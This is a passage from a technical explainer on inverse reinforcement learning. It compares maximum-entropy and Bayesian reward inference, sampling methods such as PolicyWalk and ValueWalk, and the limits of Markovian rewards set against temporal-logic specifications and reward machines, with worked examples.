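Fitting θ works as before. The learner solves the recursion for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forward through the real dynamics to get its expected features, and moves θ in the direction of the observed features minus the expected features. Gleave and Toyer describe this as alternating between solving exactly for the policy and taking one gradient step on the weights.

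### Neural-network rewards and recent work

The reward does not have to be a weighted sum of features. If a neural network computes it, the gradient has the same form, with the derivative of the total reward in place of the features. It is the average of that derivative over the demonstrations, minus its average under the current policy. The likelihood is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak, and the recursion must still be solved at every gradient step. As Gleave and Toyer recount, Maximum Entropy Deep IRL (2015) learned rewards in gridworlds from pixel images. Guided Cost Learning (2016) and Adversarial IRL (2017) did not need known dynamics and handled simulated robots with continuous movements. Guided Cost Learning estimates the total weight Z from sampled traces. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the classifier's form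 lets researchers extract a reward from it.

Work from the past two years keeps the soft Bellman policy but changes how researchers fit it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the alternation with two standard supervised-learning problems. A classifier predicts the demonstrator's action in each state, which gives an estimate of ln π. Since ln π equals Q − V, this estimate carries information about the reward, and repeated regressions solve the remaining equation. The paper reports that this method matches or outperforms maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. However, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that many rewards in one environment are consistent with the same soft policy, so predicting behaviour well does not identify the reward.

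The model is also used to learn automata. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, assume that the agent maximises discounted reward plus a fixed multiple of the entropy of its choices. That multiple acts as the inverse of λ, so halving it has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. The learner sees the agent's actions and the propositions that hold along the way, but not the rewards or the memory state of the agent's reward machine.

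The method compares what the agent does in the same place after different histories. Suppose the agent is on a tile between a charger and a drying place. If it usually heads for the charger after a dry approach and for the drying place after a wet one, its machine must be in a different memory state each time. Shehab and colleagues collect such pairs of histories and look for the smallest machine that reaches different memory states for the two histories in every pair. They prove that if the learner knows the action probabilities after every history up to a certain length, this recovers the true machine, apart from differences that could never show in the agent's behaviour in that world. An entropy-seeking agent has some chance of taking every action, so enough traces will reveal those probabilities to any desired accuracy. They leave the number of traces needed for later work, but a few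 demonstrations would not be enough.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, July 2026) uses the soft Bellman recursion inside a Bayesian method and tests that method against maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The test pooled 20 traces from two kinds of simulated expert on a ten-by-ten grid, one drawn to red objects and the other to blue. The Bayesian method inferred that there were two kinds and assigned every trace to the right one. The maximum-entropy method fits one reward to all the traces, so it scored zero at telling the experts apart, as it would on any mixed data. The two methods recovered the reward weights about equally well, with errors of 1.36 for the Bayesian method and 1.19 for maximum entropy, although the researchers note that these figures do not measure quite the same thing.

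## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a posterior over reward functions, so rewards that explain the behaviour about equally well all keep some probability. A maximum-entropy method instead returns a single list of reward weights, however few demonstrations it is given. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) sets out the Bayesian approach, treating each of the demonstrator's actions as evidence about an unknown reward.

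### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Each state s has an unknown reward R(s), and the learner starts with a prior over the list of all rewards, R. A uniform prior suits a learner that knows only the range of possible rewards. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero suits a world where most states have rewards near zero, and a beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range suits a task with a few valuable goals. Ramachandran and Amir also tried a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, and in simulated adventure games it recovered rewards better than priors that treated every state separately.

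They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, and that it follows the same policy throughout. Its actions are then independent of each other once the reward and the states are fixed. The probability of action a in state s is

Pr(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α Q\*(s, a′, R)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′. Q\* is the value of the action if optimal behaviour follows it, as in the junction-by-junction model from the taxi comparison. The number α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions, as the rationality coefficient λ does in the causal-entropy model. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

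Pr(R | X) ∝ Pr(R) × Π Pr(aᵢ | sᵢ, R),

where the product runs over the observed pairs of states and actions. The probabilities of the world's own transitions are the same for every reward, so they cancel.

The smallest useful example has one decision and two actions. Let r be the extra reward for the first action, and let α be 1. The demonstrator then chooses the first action with probability eʳ/(1 + eʳ). Suppose it does so 8 times in 10. The likelihood is highest when this probability is 0.8, which gives r = ln 4, or about 1.39. With a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1), the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

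8r − 10 ln(1 + eʳ) − r²/2.

Its derivative is zero when 8 − 10eʳ/(1 + eʳ) = r. The left-hand side is the observed number of first choices minus the expected number, a difference also used in maximum-entropy fitting. The r on the right comes from the prior and pulls the solution towards zero. The solution, called the posterior mode, is about 0.90.

| First action chosen | Maximum-likelihood r | Posterior mode | Posterior mean | Probability that the second action is better |
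|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times in 10 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 5% |
| 10 times in 10 | infinite | 1.63 | 1.71 | 0.2% |

If the demonstrator chooses the first action every time, the likelihood keeps rising as r grows, because no finite reward makes the choice certain. The prior keeps the estimate finite, and its influence shrinks as data accumulate. If the demonstrator chooses the first action 80 times in 100, the mode moves up to 1.31.

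Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator of the likelihood as a constant when they write out the posterior, although it depends on the reward. If the second action's reward is fixed at zero, dropping the denominator moves the mode in the first row from 0.90 to 8. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) and the later papers below keep the denominator.

### PolicyWalk

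A program can evaluate the posterior on a fine grid when only one number is unknown, but not when there are hundreds of states. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, instead draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

1. Pick a random reward list R from a grid of points a distance δ apart, and compute the optimal policy π for it. The method is policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, improves it wherever a better action exists, and repeats until nothing changes.
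2. Pick a neighbouring grid point R̃ at random as a proposal.
3. Compute what every action would be worth under R̃ if the agent followed π afterwards.
4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, π is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration again, starting from π, to find the policy that is.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, posterior of R̃ ÷ posterior of R). Otherwise stay at R.
6. Go back to step 2.

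The posterior's unknown constant cancels in the ratio in step 5. In the two-action example, the walk accepts a move from r = 2.0 to 2.1 about 75% of the time and always accepts the reverse move. It therefore drifts back towards values around 0.90 but still sometimes visits higher ones.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because the likelihood depends on Q\*, the action values of an optimal policy under the proposed reward. Raising the reward of one tile can change the best route from every other tile, so the learner has to solve a planning problem before it can calculate how probable a single reward function is. PolicyWalk reduces this work by storing π. While π stays optimal, the values are a linear function of the rewards, and when it stops being optimal, a few rounds of policy iteration usually find the new policy. The walk may still need many thousands of steps.

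Ramachandran and Amir prove that, under a uniform prior on N states, the walk comes close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows roughly with N². The theorem requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this loses no generality because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it changes the likelihood unless α changes too. With α fixed and rewards this small, the log-likelihood in their proof varies by only a bounded amount over all possible rewards, so the guarantee covers posteriors that differ only modestly from the prior.

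A learner can get a policy from the samples by averaging the sampled rewards and planning for the average. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward is therefore the best on average over the posterior.

### Optimal play or continued noise

The Q\* likelihood describes a demonstrator who may choose a suboptimal action now but plans as if all its later actions will be optimal. The causal-entropy model instead uses a soft Bellman recursion, which takes the value of continuing to act with the same noise. The models agree in the two-action example because nothing follows the decision.

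The Q\* model and the causal-entropy model differ when an action affects later choices. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe action (success rate 0.5) and a gamble (0.1), and gets a second attempt only if the first fails. If success is worth 1 and α = λ = 1, the second attempt is worth 0.5 under optimal play, so on the first attempt Q\* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the safe action and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the gamble. The Q\* model therefore gives the safe action a probability of 55%. In the causal-entropy model, the second attempt is worth ln(e⁰·⁵ + e⁰·¹) = 1.01, because the value includes the entropy of the second choice. The safe action is then worth 1.007 and the gamble 1.012, so this agent slightly prefers the gamble, which fails more often and so more often leads to a second choice. If success is worth 10, both models give the safe action a probability of about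 88%.

A learner that has chosen the wrong model of the demonstrator may therefore mistake noise for a preference. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine which modelling errors matter when the data are unlimited. A learner that assumes the Q\* model still finds a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. Causal-entropy agents don't meet this condition because, as the gamble shows, they may favour a worse action. If the learner needs the correct ranking of all policies, both models tolerate a wrong rationality coefficient but no other error. If the optimal policies must match exactly, neither tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure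 the resulting errors in the inferred reward and conclude that very mild misspecification can make them very large.

### One estimate or the whole posterior

A learner can use either likelihood to infer a single best estimate or a full posterior distribution, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

| Likelihood | Single estimate | Whole posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal play after the current action (Q\*) | Choi and Kim | Ramachandran and Amir |
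| Continued noise (soft Q) | Maximum causal entropy (2010) | Katupilla and Lakshminath |

Choi and Kim show that several older methods compute posterior modes. Each maximises a score for how well a reward fits the behaviour, sometimes with a penalty that expresses a preference among rewards. Taking the exponential turns the score into a likelihood and the penalty into a prior. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then has the path distribution as its likelihood and a uniform prior, so its estimate is both the maximum-likelihood estimate and the posterior mode. Maximum margin planning, one of the methods in the taxi comparison, has a Gaussian prior once its extra loss term is removed. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved a similar result for Ng and Russell's algorithm, which returns the posterior mode under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully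 known. This prior corresponds to the algorithm's penalty on large rewards.

These equivalences concern which reward scores highest, not whether every score is a plausible account of behaviour. In Ng and Russell's method for sampled traces, the score is the demonstrator's estimated value minus the optimal value, and nobody derived the exponential of that score from a model of how an agent chooses actions. The equivalences are still useful because they let a modeller add a prior to an old method. For instance, a maximum-entropy learner with a Gaussian prior would no longer return an infinite weight when the demonstrator makes the same choice ten times out of ten.

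Choi and Kim also argue that the posterior mode is a better summary than the posterior mean. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The optimal policy always takes the first action, and the learner observes this in every state. The learner knows the three middle rewards, and its priors for the other two are centred on their true values. Yet the best policy for the mean takes the wrong action in the leftmost state, whereas the best policy for the mode is correct everywhere. The mean fails because it averages over many rewards that would have produced different behaviour.

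This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's result on the mean, which is about average performance over all rewards in the posterior, including those under which the demonstrator made a mistake. Choi and Kim count any departure from the observed optimal policy as a failure, which is reasonable for an expert demonstrator but less so for an error-prone one.

In 2011, Choi and Kim computed the posterior mode by gradient ascent and compared it with the sampled posterior mean, using the same prior and likelihood. On a 24 × 24 grid with 36 unknown weights and the correct prior, the errors in the weights were similar, at 0.83 for the mode and 0.86 for the mean. The loss in value relative to the demonstrator's policy was 0.16 for the policy from the mode and 2.21 for the policy from the mean. With 144 weights, the losses were 0.45 for the mode and 0.54 for the mean. In a simulated car race, an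 expert who liked speed took 20 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the policy from the mode and 33 for the policy from the mean.

A single estimate of the reward can hide ambiguity, though. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sampled the posterior for a three-by-three grid where the agent heads for a rewarding corner that ends the episode. Some samples gave that corner a positive reward and others a mildly negative one, since an agent may go there either for the reward or to escape negative rewards on other tiles. The corner's reward was negative only in samples where other tiles also had negative rewards, so the posterior captures this dependence as well.

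### Faster samplers and variational methods

Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning only in fairly simple settings, such as small, discrete worlds. This was in large part because every sampling step required planning.

Bajgar and colleagues' method, ValueWalk, avoids that planning by reversing the calculation. Going from rewards to Q\* means solving for optimal behaviour, but going from Q\* to rewards takes one line:

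R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over actions. ValueWalk therefore proposes a list of Q-values, computes the rewards they imply, scores those rewards under the prior, and scores the Q-values directly against the demonstrations. A correction factor accounts for the change from one set of variables to the other. Each calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use the slope of the posterior to make long moves that it is still likely to accept.

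Successive samples from a random walk resemble each other, so a fair measure of speed is the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would give, called the time per effective sample. Bajgar and colleagues measured it in seconds on three grids, and their comparison includes a version of PolicyWalk that also makes long moves.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
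| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with long moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no difference between the posteriors that PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced. ValueWalk also handled three simulated control tasks with continuous states, including landing a spacecraft. Its training took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics card. AVRIL, a method that Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, took one to five minutes but needed more demonstrations to reach nearly expert performance.

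AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique as choosing a manageable family of distributions and finding the member closest to the posterior, which replaces sampling with optimisation. But AVRIL keeps only one estimate of the Q-values, which makes it overconfident about the rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values, with a neural network supplying the means, spreads and correlations. The one-line equation then gives a distribution over rewards. This step needs one approximation, because the maximum of several Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian of roughly the same mean and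 variance.

The tests of QVIRL used 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each, and 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, as they should, compared with 89% for ValueWalk's and 52% for AVRIL's. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the optimal one, policies planned for the average reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL.

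QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, with 20 demonstrations each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740. The posterior is most useful when the learner can choose its next demonstration. When QVIRL asked the expert to start where a demonstration would be most informative, it improved almost as fast as ValueWalk on the grids, whereas AVRIL stalled after ten requests.

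A posterior can also cover how many reward functions produced a set of demonstrations. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler alternates between grouping the traces and updating each group's reward. It assigns each trace to an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size times the trace's likelihood under the group's reward, or, with some probability, to a new group whose reward is drawn from the prior. It then proposes a small change to each group's reward weights and accepts or rejects it, as PolicyWalk does. The sampler told two simulated experts apart. They score the groupings with an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance.

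The two-expert test was less clean than the labels suggest because the grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the expert drawn to blue could only avoid red. With a third expert who liked black objects, the sampler found three groups but scored only 0.58 for assigning traces to them. It scored 0.48 on a grid with all three colours, because the experts' routes still overlapped.

Katupilla and Lakshminath also split the traces among several processors. With eight, the time for 100 rounds fell from 41 seconds to 8.6, but the index fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusts its own copy of the reward weights, and the program treats two copies as the same group only if they agree to within one part in a million. With sixteen processors, it counted 16 to 18 groups where there were two. The errors in the weights hardly changed, so the fault lies in how the program matches the groups. Katupilla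 and Lakshminath propose letting one process update all the weights while the others assign the traces.

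## What a formula can say that a reward cannot, and the reverse

Maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning choose among rewards in different ways, but both return a reward, usually a Markovian one. Some tasks cannot be expressed as a Markovian reward, and for others a reward fits the demonstrations but fails after a small change to the world. Formulas avoid some of these problems but have other weaknesses.

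### Tasks that depend on memory

A Markovian reward can express the drying rule only if the state includes a "wet" flag, and an observer doesn't know in advance to add one. The observer could instead record the order in which the agent last visited each colour, which is enough to tell wet from dry without storing the whole history. This takes 65 memory states per tile with four colours and nearly ten million with ten. A handful of demonstrations would visit so few of those ten million that the reward everywhere else would be a guess.

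*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces of a fixed length. For each definition, it proves that some tasks in some environments have no Markovian reward.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an example with two states and two actions, a and b, in which the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then a and b are both optimal in each state, so an agent that takes a everywhere is also optimal, although it fails the task. The paper's gridworld example is the task "always move in the same direction". A formula can state that task directly if the actions count as propositions: always north, or always south, or always east, or always west.

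Not every counterexample favours formulas. In another counterexample, the good policy differs from a bad one only in a state that the agent never reaches, so the two policies produce identical traces and a formula can't separate them either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines both, also makes clear that the limits apply to rewards that are Markovian over the environment's own states, so adding memory remains an option.

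Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In 2021 they ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies, which a designer may have but an observer is trying to infer. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derived exact conditions for when a reward can express tasks in three families: those with several objectives, those that involve aversion to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "never go anywhere you couldn't get back from". A linear temporal logic formula can't express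 that last example either, because it judges one trace at a time.

### Combining goals

Specifications can be combined with "and" or "or". Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues treat a specification as a reward of 1 for any trace that satisfies it and 0 for any other. The reward for doing both of two tasks is then the smaller of their rewards, and the reward for doing at least one is the larger. For example, an agent can earn 1 for "charge and avoid lava" only by doing both.

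The usual way to combine ordinary rewards is to add them, and a sum lets the agent trade one goal against another. Suppose that charging pays 1, a lava tile costs 0.3, and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.9. A three-step path that enters lava at step 2 and charges at step 3 scores

0.9³ × 1 − 0.9² × 0.3 = 0.729 − 0.243 = 0.486.

A ten-step path that avoids the lava scores 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so the agent enters the lava. Under the specification, the path through the lava scores 0 and the one that avoids it scores 1.

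The designer could raise the penalty. How far depends on the map.

| Length of the clean path | Penalty needed to keep the agent out of the lava |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.17 |
| 10 steps | 0.47 |
| 20 steps | 0.75 |
| 40 steps | 0.88 |

If the agent charges only once and moves never fail, a penalty of 0.9 is enough for a clean path of any length. Once there is wind, a very large penalty can keep the agent at home. Suppose the only route to the charger takes three steps, and at step 2 the wind blows the agent into lava with probability 1/32, which ends the trip. If the penalty is above about 28, the agent's expected score for the trip is negative, so it stays at home. A designer who knows the map can choose a number between 0.9 and 28, but someone who adds a newly learned reward to an old one may not know how their scales compare.

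Researchers have proposed more careful ways to combine rewards, using the softened maximum from the causal-entropy model. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues object that these methods handle only a plain "and" or "or". The methods also limit only how far the combined behaviour falls short of the best for both rewards, so the agent may still break a safety rule that one reward was meant to enforce.

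### A change of surroundings

The same paper gives an example of a learned reward failing in this way. The task leaves out the water and requires only that the agent charge and avoid lava. The researchers ran maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on their gridworld demonstrations, with features for lava, charging and being wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. When they removed the charging tile in the top left of the grid and kept the same reward and discount factor, the highest-scoring path ran through lava.

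With a discount factor of 0.69, a charger ten steps further away is worth only about 2% as much. The researchers concede that a different discount factor would fix the problem, but somebody would have to notice the fault and choose the new number, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. The formula H ¬red ∧ P yellow needs no adjustment, because it rejects every path through lava on either grid. This is a single example built to make a point, and the learner had demonstrations from only one grid. Demonstrations from several would have given it a better chance.

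Even then a suitable reward may not exist. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe an agent with two ways to reach a goal. One route always crosses a bad tile once. The other is clean with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The task is to reach the goal without touching anything bad, so the agent should always take the second route. Let the goal pay 1, each step in a bad state cost r, and the discount factor be 0.8. The two routes score

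- 0.64 − 0.8r for the route across the bad tile;
- 0.64(1 − p) − 4rp for the route that may slip.

When p = 0.1, the second route has the higher expected return if the penalty r is above 0.16. Once p reaches 0.2, no penalty makes the second route better. At p = 0.3, for example, each increase in r lowers the second route's return by 1.2 times the increase and the first route's by only 0.8 times. Under the formula "¬bad until goal", each route's score is its probability of satisfying the formula, which is 0 for the first and 1 − p for the second, so the second is better for any p below 1.

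Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task may have a suitable Markovian reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Their algorithm can search for a shared reward, but only if the designer lists the environments in advance.

### Grades and costs

A formula is either true or false of a trace, so it can't rank successes. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It shows that linear temporal logic can't put three fixed policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, because each policy scores either 0 or 1. If three clean routes to the charger take three, five and ten steps, "eventually charge" scores them all the same. A deadline such as "charge within five steps"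 separates the ten-step route from the other two, but those two still tie.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues accept that no specification of the kind they use can encode "run as fast as possible", but they reply that a modeller can often replace such a goal with a true-or-false one, such as "win the race". If the runner may lose at any moment, it will run as fast as it can to make winning more likely.

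If a rival finishes with probability 0.1 at each step, a three-step path wins with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a ten-step path with probability 0.349. These probabilities equal the discounted rewards for charging in the earlier example, so the rival plays the same role as the discount factor. The reply works well when the world contains such a rival, but when speed matters only because somebody prefers it, the modeller has to invent the risk and add it to the dynamics.

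Formulas also can't express that some failures are worse than others. Suppose the only route to the charger leads into lava 40% of the time. Staying at home is certain to fail the task, so an agent that maximises its chance of satisfying "charge and avoid lava" sets out. It would set out even if the risk were 99%, because a flat battery and a burnt robot both make the formula false. A reward function can give 1 for charging, −10 for touching lava and 0 for staying at home. Without discounting, the agent would then set out only if the risk of lava were below 1 in 11. With the formula, an agent that has touched lava also has no reason to get out, because nothing it does can make the formula true.

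A true-or-false score is also hard to learn from, because the agent gets no credit until it has done the whole task. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) instead gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" takes the largest value along the trace, and "always" takes the smallest. A monitor updates the score as the trace unfolds. In the paper's tests, agents trained on these scores did at least as well as those trained on true-or-false scores, and in some environments they completed more of the task or learned faster. Robustness in signal temporal logic grades traces in a similar way. Such scores measure how fully the agent meets a requirement, but not the time or other resources it uses. For example, "eventually close to the charger" has the same final value whether the agent gets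 close at step 3 or step 300.

### Learning to satisfy a formula

A robot may have to carry out an inferred formula in a world whose probabilities it must learn. For discounted rewards, some algorithms guarantee that the robot will very probably have a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no algorithm can provide this guarantee for a formula over infinite traces unless some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula holds. "Eventually charge" doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that hasn't charged yet may still do so later.

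Their argument uses two worlds that look alike. In each, the robot has two actions that usually do nothing. With a small probability p, one action takes it to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Until it has seen one of these rare moves, it can only guess. To be right 95% of the time, it needs at least

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. That is about 230 if p is 0.01 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no number fixed in advance is always enough. With a discounted reward, a tiny p does no harm, because the goal is then so far in the future that a wrong guess costs almost nothing.

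This result does not apply to the gridworld specifications, because they concern traces of a fixed length. For endless tasks, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) recovers a guarantee by giving the learner one more number, which describes how quickly the task can be achieved in that world. Littman and colleagues had earlier proposed changing the logic so that each operator expires with a fixed probability at every step, like the rival in the race. Suppose the task is "always stay on a good tile" and the agent slips off once in a thousand steps. On an endless trace, it satisfies the ordinary formula with probability 0. If the operator has a one-in-ten chance of expiring at each step, the probability is about 99%, and a small error in estimating the slip rate hardly changes it. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning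 Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that a related relaxation, which adds discount factors to the formula, is learnable with a guarantee.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a form between a reward and a formula, a finite automaton called a *reward machine*. At each step it outputs a numerical reward that depends on its current memory state and on which propositions are true. Some memory states may end the task. In the general version, each memory state has its own reward function over the environment's states and actions.

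Two memory states and a terminal state are enough to represent the task of charging once without touching lava or charging while wet. Each table cell gives the next memory state and the reward.

| Memory state | on red | on blue | on brown | on yellow | on any other tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start) | end, 0 | wet, 0 | dry, 0 | end, 1 | dry, 0 |
| wet | end, 0 | wet, 0 | dry, 0 | end, 0 | wet, 0 |

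The reward for a step depends on both the tile and the memory state, so it is Markovian over pairs of the two, and standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can work on the pairs. A machine with one memory state is an ordinary Markovian reward, and a machine that gives 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise is a specification. A designer can also choose rewards between these extremes. For example, a reward of 0.2 for charging while wet would make it a poor result but better than none, and a penalty of 0.01 per step would discourage delay. *About Time* (2025) extends the idea to machines that measure time and penalize delay. More recent definitions, such as the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), attach the rewards to moves between memory states. A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a tile.

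Discounting can change the task when a formula is turned into a machine. Suppose the machine above gives a reward of 1 at the charger and the discount factor is 0.9. A route that always reaches the charger in 20 steps has an expected return of 0.12. A three-step route with a 50% chance of ending in lava has an expected return of 0.36, so the agent chooses the riskier route. No translation into discounted rewards avoids this problem for every formula.

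*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) uses the long-run average reward per step instead. In its example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once on an endless trip. A Markovian reward can't capture this task, because a single visit doesn't affect the long-run average, so a car that never stops for petrol scores the same as one that stops once. A machine with three memory states (no visits, one visit, more than one) can give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The paper proves that every formula in linear temporal logic has a machine whose optimal policies satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. In general, though, the machine has to read the environment's states and actions as well as the propositions, so a new map needs a new machine.

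Combining goals is also a problem for reward machines. Two machines can run side by side, with their pair of memory states as the joint memory. But someone still has to decide how to combine their rewards, and if they add them, the agent may again get a higher total by walking through lava.

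## Scoring a formula by maximum entropy

A learner can apply the maximum-entropy model to a specification by giving a whole trace a reward of 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. In the 2018 NeurIPS paper that introduced the gridworld, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues found that a demonstration's likelihood then depends only on whether it satisfies the specification, the demonstrator's competence p, and the *random satisfaction rate* q. This rate is the probability that an agent choosing uniformly random actions would satisfy the specification.

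### The likelihood in closed form

Let u(ξ) be the probability that random actions would produce the trace ξ. Let φ(ξ) be 1 if ξ satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. With φ(ξ) as the only feature, the path distribution of the 2008 model becomes

P(ξ) = u(ξ) × exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z.

Under random actions, the satisfying traces have a total probability of q and the violating ones 1 − q. The model multiplies the first group by e^λ/Z and the second by 1/Z, so the modelled agent succeeds with probability qe^λ/Z and fails with probability (1 − q)/Z. The learner chooses λ to make the success rate equal p, which gives

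qe^λ / Z = p and (1 − q) / Z = 1 − p.

Dividing the first equation by q and the second by 1 − q gives the two multipliers directly:

- if ξ satisfies φ, then P(ξ) = u(ξ) × p/q;
- if ξ violates φ, then P(ξ) = u(ξ) × (1 − p)/(1 − q).

Neither λ nor Z appears in the result. Vazquez-Chanlatte also solves for the rationality coefficient, λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)). In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, the demonstrator succeeds 50% of the time (p = 0.5) and random actions succeed 30% of the time (q = 0.3), so λ = 0 − (−0.85) = 0.85, as before.

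Suppose an agent makes five moves in a world without chance, so that there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible traces. If 51 of them satisfy the task, q is about 0.05. If the demonstrator succeeds nine times in ten, each satisfying trace is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as probable as under random actions, and each violating trace is about a tenth as probable. The 51 satisfying traces share the probability of 0.9 equally, so if the task allowed 510 traces, each would receive a tenth as much. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that this is the size principle from research on how people learn concepts, and that q extends it to worlds with chance, where counting traces would not be enough.

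The model multiplies the probability of every successful trace under random actions by the same multiplier. An odd detour to a drying tile doesn't change that multiplier, so the detour is evidence for the drying rule only because the rule has a lower q. The closed form also has the path distribution's weakness when outcomes depend on chance. It is accurate if the world is deterministic or the agent fixes its moves in advance.

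### The score per demonstration

If k of N independent demonstrations satisfy the specification, the logarithm of their joint probability is

constant + k ln(p/q) + (N − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The constant is the log-probability of the demonstrations under random actions, which is the same for every specification. The learner doesn't know p, so Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues estimate it as k/N, the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy the specification under consideration. Dividing by N then gives a score per demonstration:

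p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a coin that succeeds with probability p and one that succeeds with probability q. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose all five of five demonstrations satisfy a specification with q = 0.05. The estimate of p is 1, the second term is zero, and the score is ln 20, or 3.0 nats per demonstration. The total is 15 nats, so the demonstrations are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as probable under the maximum-entropy model as under random actions. Vazquez-Chanlatte interprets the score as a measure of how atypical the demonstrations would be of a random agent. Here a random agent would satisfy the specification in all five attempts with probability 0.05⁵, about three in ten million.

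| Demonstrations satisfied | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
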